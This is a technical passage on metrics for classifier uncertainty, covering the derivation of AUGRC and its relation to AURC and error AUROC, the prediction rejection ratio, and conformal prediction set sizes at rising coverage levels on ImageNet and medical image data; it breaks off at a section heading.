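Because the weights fall in equal steps, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and error AUROC. To see why, draw two predictions at random and use the second as the threshold, accepting everything at least as certain as it. Averaging over all acceptance rates amounts to choosing the threshold in this way, so AUGRC is the probability that the first prediction is wrong and also more certain than the second. This can happen in two ways:

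- Both predictions are wrong, with probability (1 − acc)², where acc is the accuracy. The first is the more certain one half the time, which contributes (1 − acc)² / 2.
- The first is wrong and the second right, with probability acc × (1 − acc). The wrong one is more certain in a share 1 − AUROC of such pairs.

Adding the two gives the formula of Traub and colleagues:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

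For the ten predictions, the AUGRC is 5/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3² / 2 = 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095. The ranking with errors at 3, 9 and 10 has the same AUGRC, and the one with errors at 5, 7 and 9 has 0.105. AUGRC therefore puts the three rankings in the same order as error AUROC.

The first term is the part due to misordered pairs, and the second is the AUGRC of an oracle ranking. With an uninformative score, AUROC is 0.5 and the expression reduces to half the error rate.

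Twice the AUGRC is the probability that the more confident of two random predictions is wrong, which is 0.19 in the example. This happens when both predictions are wrong, or when only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues also explain AUGRC as this probability, but they leave out the factor of two, which is needed because either prediction can be the confident error.

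The formula guarantees that AUGRC improves when either accuracy or error AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Traub and colleagues call this property monotonicity. AURC lacks it, as the rankings above show, and so do some other published metrics. For example, F1-AUC, for which higher is better, is 0.71 for a classifier that is right 56% of the time and ranks its errors perfectly, but 0.61 for a classifier that makes no errors.

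Monotonicity does not determine how AUGRC should change when accuracy improves and error AUROC gets worse, or the reverse. Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 95.3% and an error AUROC of 93.7%, which gives an AUGRC of 0.0039. Near those values, one percentage point of accuracy affects AUGRC as much as about 2.3 points of error AUROC. A method with more accurate labels and a worse uncertainty score can therefore have a better AUGRC. Galil and colleagues' objection to AURC, that gains in accuracy can be mistaken for gains in uncertainty estimation, also applies to AUGRC.

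Monotonicity is one of five requirements that Traub and colleagues set for such a metric. The others are that it should:

- respond to both accuracy and ranking;
- measure ranking quality by how far the order is from the best possible one;
- work with any kind of confidence score;
- work with errors other than right or wrong.

They find that only AUGRC meets all five requirements. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the requirement about distance from the best order almost forces the weights to fall in equal steps. Someone who wants confident errors to count for more would reject that requirement.

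### Thirteen scores on six data sets

Traub and colleagues reused the benchmark from Jaeger and colleagues' 2022 study to find out how often the choice of metric matters. They ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on six image collections: wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a regrouped version of ImageNet (BREEDS). The scores included the largest softmax probability, entropy, versions of both with Monte Carlo dropout, and several that require special training.

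Each test set is only a sample, so they drew 500 bootstrap samples from it, each with as many images as the original set, chosen at random with replacement. They ranked the scores on every sample and averaged the ranks. On five of the six data sets, the top three scores under AUGRC differed from those under AURC.

#### Two scores on CIFAR-10

Traub and colleagues examined one disagreement between the metrics in detail. Deep Gamblers is a training method based on betting theory, in which the network divides a stake among the labels and can hold part of it back. The share held back is the uncertainty score. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better error AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout with entropy, but dropout had the better AURC.

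On the original test images, Deep Gamblers ranked eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC (0.00440). The dropout score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC (0.00473).

Of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors on the 10,000 images, four were among its most confident 27% of predictions. Each of these four has a weight of at least 1.3 in AURC, while the average error in Ding and colleagues' network, which was about as accurate, has a weight of 0.09. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both networks and found images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

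Wrong labels distort AURC much more than AUGRC. If a wrong label made the most confident prediction of Ding and colleagues' network count as an error, AURC would rise by 22% and AUGRC by less than 3%. However, high confidence on an ambiguous image, such as a blurred animal, is a real fault in a classifier's uncertainty score, and a metric should reflect it.

#### How much the ranking changed

The count of five data sets out of six overstates how much the ranking depends on the metric. Several of the scores have settings, such as whether to train with dropout, that researchers must choose on separate validation images. Traub and colleagues chose them once using AURC and once using AUGRC, so some of the changes in rank come from comparing differently trained networks.

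They also published the ranks on the original test sets, with the same settings for both metrics. The same three scores led under both metrics on four of the six data sets, all except CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all six, at least one score was first or joint first under both. The differences on SVHN were tiny, with AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00341 for the top four scores.

On the regrouped ImageNet data, entropy from a network trained with Deep Gamblers ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC when the settings for each ranking were chosen by the same metric. With settings chosen by AUGRC for both rankings, it was joint first under AURC and second under AUGRC. Choosing settings by AURC may have worked badly because a few validation images decided the result, but there were only two training runs per method on this data set, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

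Traub and colleagues tested whether each ranking was stable by comparing the scores in pairs across the 500 bootstrap samples, and most differences were statistically significant. The test is easy to pass because it treats the 500 samples as independent evidence, although they all come from the same images. A score that does better in only about 60% of the samples can count as significantly better. The results show that AURC and AUGRC differ systematically on these test images, but they are weaker evidence of whether either ranking would hold on new ones.

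A researcher looking for the best score would therefore usually have chosen the same one with either metric. The choice of metric matters more for a claim that a new method is slightly better than an established one, because that claim may depend on a handful of images.

### Is the extra weight a mistake?

Traub and colleagues agree that selective error is the right quantity at a fixed threshold. Suppose a hospital's classifier processes 1,000 scans, accepts 100 and mislabels 5 of those. A patient whose scan it accepted has a 5% risk of a wrong label. The undetected-error rate is only 0.5%, mainly because it also counts the 900 scans that specialists read, so it understates this patient's risk.

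They object to averaging selective error over many thresholds. They argue that a developer wants to know the risk for any patient who enters the system, before anyone knows whose scans it will accept. In their view, the average measures error only among patients whose scans were accepted, and that group changes with the threshold.

At any given acceptance rate, the undetected-error rate is the selective error multiplied by the acceptance rate, so the system with the lower selective error also has the lower undetected-error rate. AURC and AUGRC can rank two systems differently only because AURC weights the selective error equally at all acceptance rates, whereas AUGRC weights it in proportion to the acceptance rate.

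| Acceptance rate | Share of the weight in AURC | Share of the weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% to 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% to 100% | 20% | 36% |

For most applications, the weights in AUGRC are more realistic, because a system that accepts only a tenth of its cases saves the specialists little work. But a user with a strict accuracy target may have to reject most cases, and the most confident errors then determine whether the target can be met.

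Averaging over only the plausible range of rejection rates, as Galil and colleagues suggest, avoids both sets of weights. Over rejection rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, the running example has a mean selective error of 0.257. The ranking with errors at positions 3, 9 and 10 has a mean of 0.216, the same as an oracle ranking, although the full AURC favoured the running example. In this range, the classifier always accepts the error at position 3 or 4, so its exact position doesn't affect the result. The second ranking does better because it puts its other two errors last. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest a partial AUGRC when some acceptance rates are known to be irrelevant.

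Confident errors can do more harm than others, because people are less likely to check a label that comes with high confidence, and an automated system may act on it before anyone sees it. This is a good reason to give such errors some extra weight, as AURC does, but it doesn't justify AURC's particular weights. It doesn't imply that one error at the top of a list of 10,000 should count as much as 190 near the bottom, or that this ratio should grow with the test set. A user who knows that some errors are more harmful can build suitable weights into the metric directly.

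### Does AURC contain the same information as AUROC?

Pignet and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the area that Geifman and colleagues introduced, which they call G-AUC. For a fixed classifier, it says,

G-AUC = (1 − acc)² + 2 × (1 − AUROC) × (1 − acc) × acc

When only the uncertainty score changes, accuracy stays constant, so each G-AUC value corresponds to exactly one error AUROC value. Pignet and colleagues conclude that benchmarks will lead to the same conclusions with either metric.

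G-AUC depends only on accuracy and error AUROC, so it differs from AURC, as the table of three rankings shows. The rankings with errors at positions 4, 8 and 10 and at positions 3, 9 and 10 could come from two scores for the same classifier. They have the same accuracy and error AUROC but different AURCs, so AURC cannot be calculated from accuracy and AUROC alone.

The right-hand side of the lemma is exactly twice AUGRC. For the running example it gives 0.19, while AURC is 0.153. The proof in the appendix explains the difference. It begins by defining G-AUC as

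P(first prediction wrong | first prediction at least as certain as the second)

for two random predictions, and one line later labels the same quantity AURC. But this is the chance that the more certain of two random predictions is wrong. AURC is an average of ratios, as Zhou and colleagues write it, whereas the definition in the lemma's proof is a ratio of averages.

For the ten predictions, the numbers of accepted errors as k goes from 1 to 10 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. AURC divides each number by its own k and averages the results, which gives 0.153. Pooling the counts before dividing gives 11 errors among 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 accepted predictions, or 0.20. (The lemma's 0.19 is slightly lower because its proof assumes that two random predictions never tie, whereas the pooled count also compares each prediction with itself.) Pooling gives more weight to thresholds that accept more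 predictions, so a confident error loses the extra influence it has on AURC.

The lemma is therefore correct for AUGRC, and so is the conclusion about benchmarks as long as the classifier stays the same. The conclusion doesn't hold for AURC. Traub and colleagues could not have found so many differences between the rankings if AURC and AUGRC were equivalent, although some of their comparisons also involved different classifiers.

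Ranking predictions by their true probability of error gives both the highest possible error AUROC and the lowest expected AURC. The expected AURC is lowest because this ranking assigns the largest weights to the predictions least likely to be wrong. The two metrics differ only in how they compare real scores, which all fall short of this ideal ranking.

### The prediction rejection ratio

Another metric turns out to be error AUROC on a different scale. The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, assumes that an expert corrects every rejected prediction. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, describe it as follows. One replaces the model's predictions with correct answers, the most uncertain first, and plots the error rate over all cases against the share replaced. One then compares this curve with two others:

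- Replacing predictions in random order lowers the error rate, on average, along a straight line that reaches zero when every prediction has been replaced.
- An oracle ranking lowers it along a steeper line that reaches zero as soon as the number of replacements equals the number of errors.

PRR = (area between the score's curve and the random line) / (area between the oracle's curve and the random line)

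An oracle ranking has a PRR of 1, and an uninformative score has a PRR of 0. A negative value means the score tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

When each prediction is simply right or wrong, the errors that remain after the replacements are the undetected ones. The score's curve is therefore the AUGRC curve drawn from right to left, and the area under it is AUGRC. With an error rate of e, the area under the random line is e/2 and the area under the oracle's is e²/2, so

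PRR = (e/2 − AUGRC) / (e/2 − e²/2)

Substituting the formula for AUGRC, with acc = 1 − e, turns the numerator into e × (1 − e) × (AUROC − ½). The denominator is e × (1 − e) / 2. Dividing one by the other leaves

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

For the ten predictions, the three areas are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.045, and PRR is 0.055 / 0.105 = 0.524, the same as 2 × 16/21 − 1. A classification study that reports both PRR and error AUROC reports one result twice. The different scales can also mislead a reader who compares studies, because a PRR of 0.70 may look mediocre beside an error AUROC of 0.85 even though the two are equivalent.

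Malinin and Gales say that PRR is independent of classification performance and so can be used to compare models with different error rates. The formula shows that PRR is independent only in the same limited sense as error AUROC.

The result depends on correcting the rejected predictions. If one drops them instead, the curve shows selective error. The same ratio of areas for the ten predictions is then 0.62, which equals one minus the rescaled AURC of Cattelan and Silva. Confident errors again carry extra weight, and the link with AUROC no longer holds.

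#### Errors of different sizes

Unlike AUROC, PRR can account for the size of errors. Malinin and Gales used it for speech recognition and machine translation, where an output is rarely completely right or completely wrong. They scored transcripts by word error rate, which compares the number of mistakes with the number of words spoken. For translations they used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

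With graded errors, PRR is the covariance between the size of an error and its place in the uncertainty ranking, divided by the largest possible value of that covariance. An uncertainty score gets a high PRR by ranking the worst outputs as the most uncertain. Small errors have little effect on PRR, even if there are many of them.

The best uncertainty score in the tests was generally the average negative log-probability of the words (or parts of words) in the output, computed from an ensemble of networks. Its PRR was 66% on clear recordings of people reading books and 72% on more difficult recordings. It was 46% for translation from English into German and 39% for English into French.

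Malinin and Gales attribute the lower figures for translation partly to how they measured errors. A good translation may use different words from the reference and so have a low BLEU score. If the model was rightly confident in that translation, its confidence lowers the PRR, much as confidence in a correct answer does in image classification when the label is wrong.

The ratio also does not show how much improvement was possible. In the speech data, a few transcripts contained most of the mistakes, so replacing them first could improve the average quickly. In translation, nearly every sentence fell somewhat short of the reference, and even an oracle ranking did little better than random replacement. A PRR of 46% in translation means that the score achieved almost half of a small possible improvement.

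## Prediction-set sizes on ImageNet as required coverage rises

The size of a prediction set, unlike most of the metrics so far, depends on where the classifier ranked the true label when its prediction was wrong. This matters to a doctor, who needs to know the most likely diagnosis and also which dangerous diagnoses are still possible. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient who most likely has a stomach ache but may have stomach cancer. A prediction set can list both. The mean set size, the average number of labels listed, measures how far the classifier narrows down the possibilities.

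### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. The version that researchers most often use for images, according to *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), is split conformal prediction. It needs n labelled examples that played no part in training the classifier. For a target coverage of 1 − α (so α is 0.1 for 90%), one proceeds as follows:

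1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher when label y fits input x less well.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n held-out examples.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cut-off.
4. For each new input, list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

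The simplest score is the label's rank by predicted probability, with 1 for the most probable label. The sets are then top-k sets, which contain the k most probable labels, with the same k for every input.

Suppose the held-out examples are the ten predictions from the running example and the classifier has a thousand labels. The true label ranked first for the seven correct predictions. Suppose it ranked second, third and twelfth for the errors at positions 4, 8 and 10. The sorted scores are then seven 1s, followed by 2, 3 and 12.

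| Target coverage | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the cut-off | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Labels in each set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1,000 |

At 95% coverage, the cut-off should be the eleventh score, but there are only ten. The cut-off is therefore infinite, and every prediction set contains every label.

If a new example comes from the same source as the n held-out ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The prediction set contains the true label whenever that score falls within the first ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ places, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Both bounds hold even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

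This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally probable. The assumption fails when the new inputs differ from the held-out ones. ImageNet-V2, for example, is a later collection of test images for the same thousand labels. The five most probable labels from the ResNet-152 network included the true one for 94.0% of the original ImageNet test images but only 87.6% of the newer ones. Prediction sets could lose coverage in the same way when a hospital changes its scanner. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) found in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* that prediction sets built by other methods also lost coverage as the images became more distorted.

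The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. It can reach 90% coverage by including the true label only for the people it has memorised. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or uselessly large prediction sets.

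### Three scoring rules

Top-k sets are equally long for easy and difficult images. Three other scoring rules use the class probabilities to vary the length:

- **Least ambiguous sets (LAC)** use the score 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y. The set contains every label whose probability reaches a fixed level.
- **Adaptive prediction sets (APS)** add up the probabilities from the most probable label down to y, including y itself.
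- **Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS)** start from the APS score and add a penalty λ for every place that y lies below place k_reg in the order.

For photograph P from the first section, with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1, the scores are:

| Label | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| fox | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

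APS and RAPS often count only a random fraction of the label's own probability, so that coverage matches the target instead of slightly exceeding it. This changes a set by at most one label.

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) notes that LAC gives the smallest possible mean set size if the probabilities are correct. The reasoning resembles that behind Chow's rule. Adding label y to the set for input x increases the set's size by one and its chance of containing the true label by p_y(x). Including the most probable labels across all inputs therefore reaches a given coverage with the smallest mean set size. However, coverage can differ greatly between inputs. APS aims to even it out, since if the probabilities are correct, a set whose probabilities add up to 90% has a 90% chance of containing the true label for that input.

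A real classifier's probabilities are least reliable for unlikely labels, which is a problem for APS. Suppose ten labels share 95% of the probability and the other 990 have about 0.005% each. Raising the APS cut-off from 0.95 to 0.96 then adds 198 labels to the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the order of such labels is mostly random, so a few held-out images whose true label is among them can make the sets very large. The penalty in RAPS prevents this. With λ = 0.001, each of these labels raises the score by about 0.00105 instead of 0.00005, so the same increase in the cut-off adds only nine labels.

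### Nine classifiers at 90% and 95%

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the rules on nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 69% and 79%. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20,000 test images at random to set the cut-off and another 20,000 to measure coverage and size. They chose λ and k_reg on separate images. These are the mean set sizes for five of the classifiers (the study gives LAC sizes only for 90%):

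| Classifier | Accuracy | Top-k, 90% | Top-k, 95% | APS, 90% | APS, 95% | RAPS, 90% | RAPS, 95% | LAC, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 5.64 | 19.7 | 46.3 | 2.00 | 4.21 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 6.36 | 10.4 | 22.5 | 2.11 | 4.40 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 3.14 | 8.12 | 12.3 | 26.2 | 2.57 | 5.57 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 33.2 | 4.43 | 11.7 | 3.64 |
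| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 20.3 | 89.1 | 168 | 5.32 | 18.5 | 4.06 |

Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the size of the RAPS sets for the best classifiers and more than triples it for Inception, so the gap between good and bad classifiers widens.

ResNeXt-101 is almost ten points more accurate than ResNet-18 and has much smaller prediction sets under three of the four scoring rules, but it has larger sets under APS. Mean set size depends on both the classifier and the scoring rule, so comparing classifiers under only one rule can give the wrong impression of both.

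The advantage of RAPS over APS comes partly from tuning. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the RAPS penalty, λ, to make the sets small, and APS has no such setting. For ResNet-152 at 90% coverage, the mean size was 11.2 labels without a penalty and 2.1 with the best penalty they tried. LAC gave even smaller sets without tuning. Angelopoulos and colleagues still prefer RAPS, because LAC's small sets include the true label less often for difficult images.

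The same classifiers produced much larger prediction sets on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, even after the researchers set new cut-offs using ImageNet-V2 images. For ResNet-152, the RAPS sets grew from 2.11 to 5.69 labels at 90% coverage, and from 4.40 to 16.2 at 95%.

### Why the last few percent need so many labels

To cover the last few percent of inputs, the sets have to include labels to which the classifier assigns very low probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues tallied the rank ResNet-152 gave the true label for 20,000 images. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

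| Place of the true label | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 | 11–100 | 101–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 15,668 | 2,578 | 717 | 334 | 622 | 81 |
| Share of images up to this place | 78.3% | 91.2% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average coverage gained per label (percentage points) | 78.3 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

For top-k sets, adding the kth label raises coverage by the share of images whose true label is ranked kth. The second and third labels together add almost 13 percentage points. Between ranks 11 and 100, each additional point of coverage takes about 29 labels on average. Rules that vary the set size by image can save some of these labels, but they can't predict exactly which images need large sets.

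Wrong labels in the test data also make prediction sets larger. If about 12% of ImageNet's original labels are incorrect, as Volkov and colleagues found, prediction sets with 99% coverage must include the incorrect label for at least eleven in twelve of those images. Some of the extra size at 99% would therefore remain even if the classifier recognised every object.

Because the growth depends on how far down the true label can fall, the better of two classifiers at one coverage level may be the worse at another. Here are the lengths of the top-k sets that two invented classifiers need:

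| Required coverage | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Only Model A is right at least 90% of the time, and it is the better choice for a user who needs 90% or 95% coverage. At 99% coverage, Model B's lists are less than a third as long as A's, because A ranks the true label 39th or lower for more than 1% of inputs. A doctor who must not overlook a rare disease might have to consider 39 candidate diagnoses with A and 11 with B. Accuracy, error AUROC and the usual AURC can't show this reversal.

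### Results up to 99% coverage

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of reversal between real methods. It measures set sizes at four coverage levels and also tests a modified version of each rule, which multiplies all the scores for an image by a factor based on the network's raw outputs. The factor is larger when at least one raw output is high, which tends to happen for images like those in the training data. Multiplying by it makes the sets smaller for such images and larger for unfamiliar ones. The coverage guarantee still applies because the product is also a nonconformity score.

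For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the mean sizes over ten trials were:

| Required coverage | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 1.60 | 3.99 | 11.72 | 39.08 |
| APS with the factor | 1.66 | 3.84 | 10.11 | 32.93 |
| RAPS | 1.77 | 4.22 | 10.56 | 37.01 |
| RAPS with the factor | 1.76 | 3.88 | 9.18 | 31.47 |

As required coverage rises from 90% to 99%, the permitted share of misses falls from 10% to 1% and the APS sets become 24 times as large. The factor brings no real benefit at 90% coverage but makes the sets about 15% smaller at 99%. Many papers test only at 90%, which would have made the factor look useless.

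APS produces smaller sets than RAPS at 90% and 95% coverage, and larger ones at 97.5% and 99%. The difference at 97.5% is much larger than the variation between trials, but the difference at 99% is less certain. Akhavan Attar and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, where APS had slightly larger sets at 90% (7.56 labels against 7.37) and smaller ones at 99% (46.81 against 50.64). The ImageNet results therefore don't establish that RAPS is the better rule for high coverage in general.

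The new APS figure of 1.60 labels is far below the 12.3 that a ResNet-50 needed for 90% coverage in the 2020 study. It is even below the 2.05 that LAC needed then, so the networks or their probabilities must have differed. ResNet-50 is a design that researchers have trained in several ways. The version in the 2020 study classified 76.1% of the images correctly, while the version in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (Jang and Lee, 2025) classified 80.8%. The softmax temperature matters too, because a lower temperature leaves less probability for the hundreds of unlikely labels that make APS sets long. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes APS sets as much larger than LAC sets, which is true of the 2020 results but seems to depend on the network as much as on the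 rule.

### How many held-out examples high coverage needs

The rank in step 3 of the procedure must not exceed n, or every set will contain every label. This requires

n ≥ (1 − α) / α

which comes to 9 held-out examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The requirement applies to each group separately if one wants the guarantee group by group. The ImageNet test collection has 50 images per label, so 99% coverage for each label separately is out of reach, even if one uses every image to set the cut-offs.

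Meeting the minimum doesn't make coverage precise. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples, and any actual set gives a cut-off that is somewhat too high or too low. As *Max-Rank* (2023) explains, realized coverage is itself a random quantity that depends on how many examples one has held out. Its standard deviation is roughly

√(α(1 − α) / n)

With 1,000 held-out examples, this variation is about 0.9 percentage points at 90% coverage and 0.3 points at 99%. The variation at 99% is larger relative to the permitted misses, because only 1% of the sets may miss the true label and 0.3 points is nearly a third of that. A hospital that aims for ten misses per thousand patients could easily get thirteen. At 90%, the variation is less than a tenth of the permitted misses, and the hospital would need about 10,000 held-out examples to match that at 99%.

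The variation also affects set size. In the ResNet-152 counts, 0.3 points of coverage corresponds to about nine labels at the average rate for places 11 to 100. A difference of a few labels between two methods at 99% coverage may therefore come from the choice of held-out images. Holding out more images leaves fewer for training, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* criticises split conformal prediction for this reason.

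### Checking coverage before comparing sizes

Set sizes are comparable only at equal coverage, so Kompa and colleagues recommend reporting coverage and size together. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of what can happen otherwise in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compiled more than 242,000 retinal photographs and trained classifiers to detect three eye diseases, one at a time. Each photograph was labelled either healthy or diseased, so a prediction set could contain no label, one or both.

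The researchers built sets with a nominal coverage of 90%, first directly from the classifiers' probabilities ("raw" sets) and then with split conformal prediction. For each classifier, the table gives the lowest and highest coverage over the three diseases and four ways of computing the probabilities:

| Classifier | Raw sets | Conformal sets |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose vision transformer | 11.8% to 37.3% | 86.8% to 90.9% |
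| Transformer pretrained on retinal photographs | 2.4% to 37.0% | 86.0% to 92.1% |
| Transformer trained with a loss meant to improve calibration | 0% to 0.2% | 87.7% to 95.2% |

Jebeli and colleagues don't explain how they built the raw sets, but many of them must have been empty or contained only the less probable label. Going by the reported error rates after rejecting the most uncertain tenth, the classifiers were right for at least 64% of the photographs, so listing just the predicted label would have reached that coverage. One rule that would explain the results is to list a label only if its probability is at least 90%. A classifier that never gives such a high probability would then return only empty sets, and would rank best by mean set size despite having zero coverage.

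Even the conformal sets can't yet be compared fairly by size, because their coverage ranges from 86.0% to 95.2%. Both extremes come from glaucoma, for which the sources list at most 851 test photographs. The researchers used a fifth of the test data to set the cut-offs. With 170 photographs held out for this, realized coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and measuring it on the remaining photographs adds about one more point. Chance could therefore account for most of the spread. The researchers did not systematically evaluate set size, and they recommend that future work report it alongside coverage.

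### What the mean leaves out

A few very long sets can raise the mean far above the median. For ResNet-152 with APS at 90% coverage, 58% of the 20,000 sets in the study by Angelopoulos and colleagues had at most one label, so the median was no more than 1, while the mean was over 10. Only 552 sets had more than 100 labels, but they added at least 2.8 labels to the mean. For a user who reads the sets, the median describes a typical case, and the share of sets too long to read describes the worst cases. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports the share of sets with more than one label next to the mean. At 95% coverage on ImageNet, its method produced far fewer such sets than LAC, and its mean was only slightly higher.

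The mean set size can also be small because the sets often miss the true label on difficult inputs. With ResNet-152, LAC's sets averaged only 1.76 labels per image, but they almost never contained the true label when the network ranked it seventh or lower. APS's sets contained the true label for 55% of the images where the network ranked it between 11th and 100th. Both rules reached 90% coverage overall because LAC covered nearly all the images that the network labelled correctly, while APS missed 5% of them.

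Jang and Lee measured this unevenness on nine newer classifiers. They sorted ImageNet images by how much a little random noise changed the classifier's output, divided them into equal groups, and found the group whose coverage was furthest from the 90% target. Averaged over the classifiers, the gap was 30 points for LAC, 16 for RAPS and 6.5 for APS. Coverage can't exceed the target by more than 10 points, so a gap of 30 points must mean coverage of about 60%. A hospital that compared the rules only by mean set size would choose LAC, and the sets for patients with the least clear scans would omit the correct diagnosis more often. These coverage gaps don't measure whether longer sets identify wrong predictions.

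#### Empty sets

If a classifier's accuracy exceeds the required coverage, listing only its top label for each input gives more coverage than required. A classifier that is right 95% of the time can bring its coverage down to 90% only by sometimes returning an empty set or a set that omits the correct label. LAC returns an empty set when no label's probability reaches its threshold, so its mean set size can fall below 1.

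*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a mean set size of 0.74 for LAC on PathMNIST, a collection of pathology images. LAC produced empty sets for 25.7% of the images and single-label sets for the rest. Coverage was 73%, far below the 90% target. Such a shortfall would be practically impossible if the held-out and test images were exchangeable, so the images probably differed or the procedure departed from the standard one. When LAC did give a label, it was right about 98% of the time, so it did well as a classifier that rejects a quarter of its cases.

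RAPS listed exactly one label for 99.9% of the same images and reached 92% coverage because the classifier was that accurate. The sets gave users no more information than the ordinary predictions, although their mean size of 1.00 would look ideal in a table. The coverage target was too low for this classifier, so a comparison at 95% or 99% would have been more useful.

#### Problems with few classes

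Mean set size can't exceed the number of labels, so in problems with few classes it can grow only a little as required coverage rises. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, applied split conformal prediction to cancer classifiers at 90% coverage. On a breast-cancer task with three classes, the sets averaged 1.99 labels. RAPS needed about as many on ImageNet with ResNet-152, where two labels are a far smaller share of the 1,000 classes.

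Random guessing provides a baseline. Including each label with probability 0.9, regardless of the image, gives 90% coverage and a mean set size of 0.9 times the number of classes, which is 2.7 labels for the breast-cancer task and 900 for ImageNet. The cancer classifier's sets were about a quarter smaller than this baseline, and the ImageNet classifier's were more than 99% smaller.

The same limit affects comparisons between data sets at high coverage. Akhavan Attar and colleagues found that at 90% coverage, APS sets were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on ImageNet (3.17 labels against 1.60), but at 99% they were smaller (25.79 against 39.08). The sets at 99% contained about a quarter of the classes in CIFAR-100 but only 4% of those in ImageNet.

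### Plotting size against every coverage level

Since results depend so much on the required coverage, Smirnov (2023), in *Coverage vs Acceptance-Error Curves for Conformal Classification Models*, proposed plotting them for all coverage levels at once. The vertical axis shows coverage and the horizontal axis shows the average share of wrong labels that the sets include:

share of wrong labels = (mean set size − coverage) / (K − 1)

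where K is the number of classes. A better classifier's curve rises faster, and if two curves cross, the plot shows at which coverage levels each classifier is preferable.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen true label fits its input better, according to the nonconformity score, than a randomly chosen wrong label fits the same or another input. Like error AUROC, it is an ROC area, but it compares true labels with wrong labels, whereas error AUROC compares wrong predictions with right ones. On twenty small data sets, Smirnov obtained areas between 0.71 and nearly 1, and their correlation with five older measures of set efficiency averaged 0.74.

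With a thousand classes, the area is almost useless for telling classifiers apart. Using each label's rank as its score and counting ties as one half, the area for the ten predictions is 0.9986, even though the classifier was wrong three times out of ten and needed 12 labels for 90% coverage. The area is so high because the classifier ranks the true label above nearly all of the 999 wrong ones, even when its prediction is wrong. At 99% coverage, Model A's 40 labels and Model B's 12 include only 3.9% and 1.1% of the wrong labels, so the difference between the models appears at the far left of the plot. Plotting mean set size on a logarithmic axis against coverage from 90% to 99% would show the difference much more clearly.

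## Whether larger prediction sets identify wrong predictions

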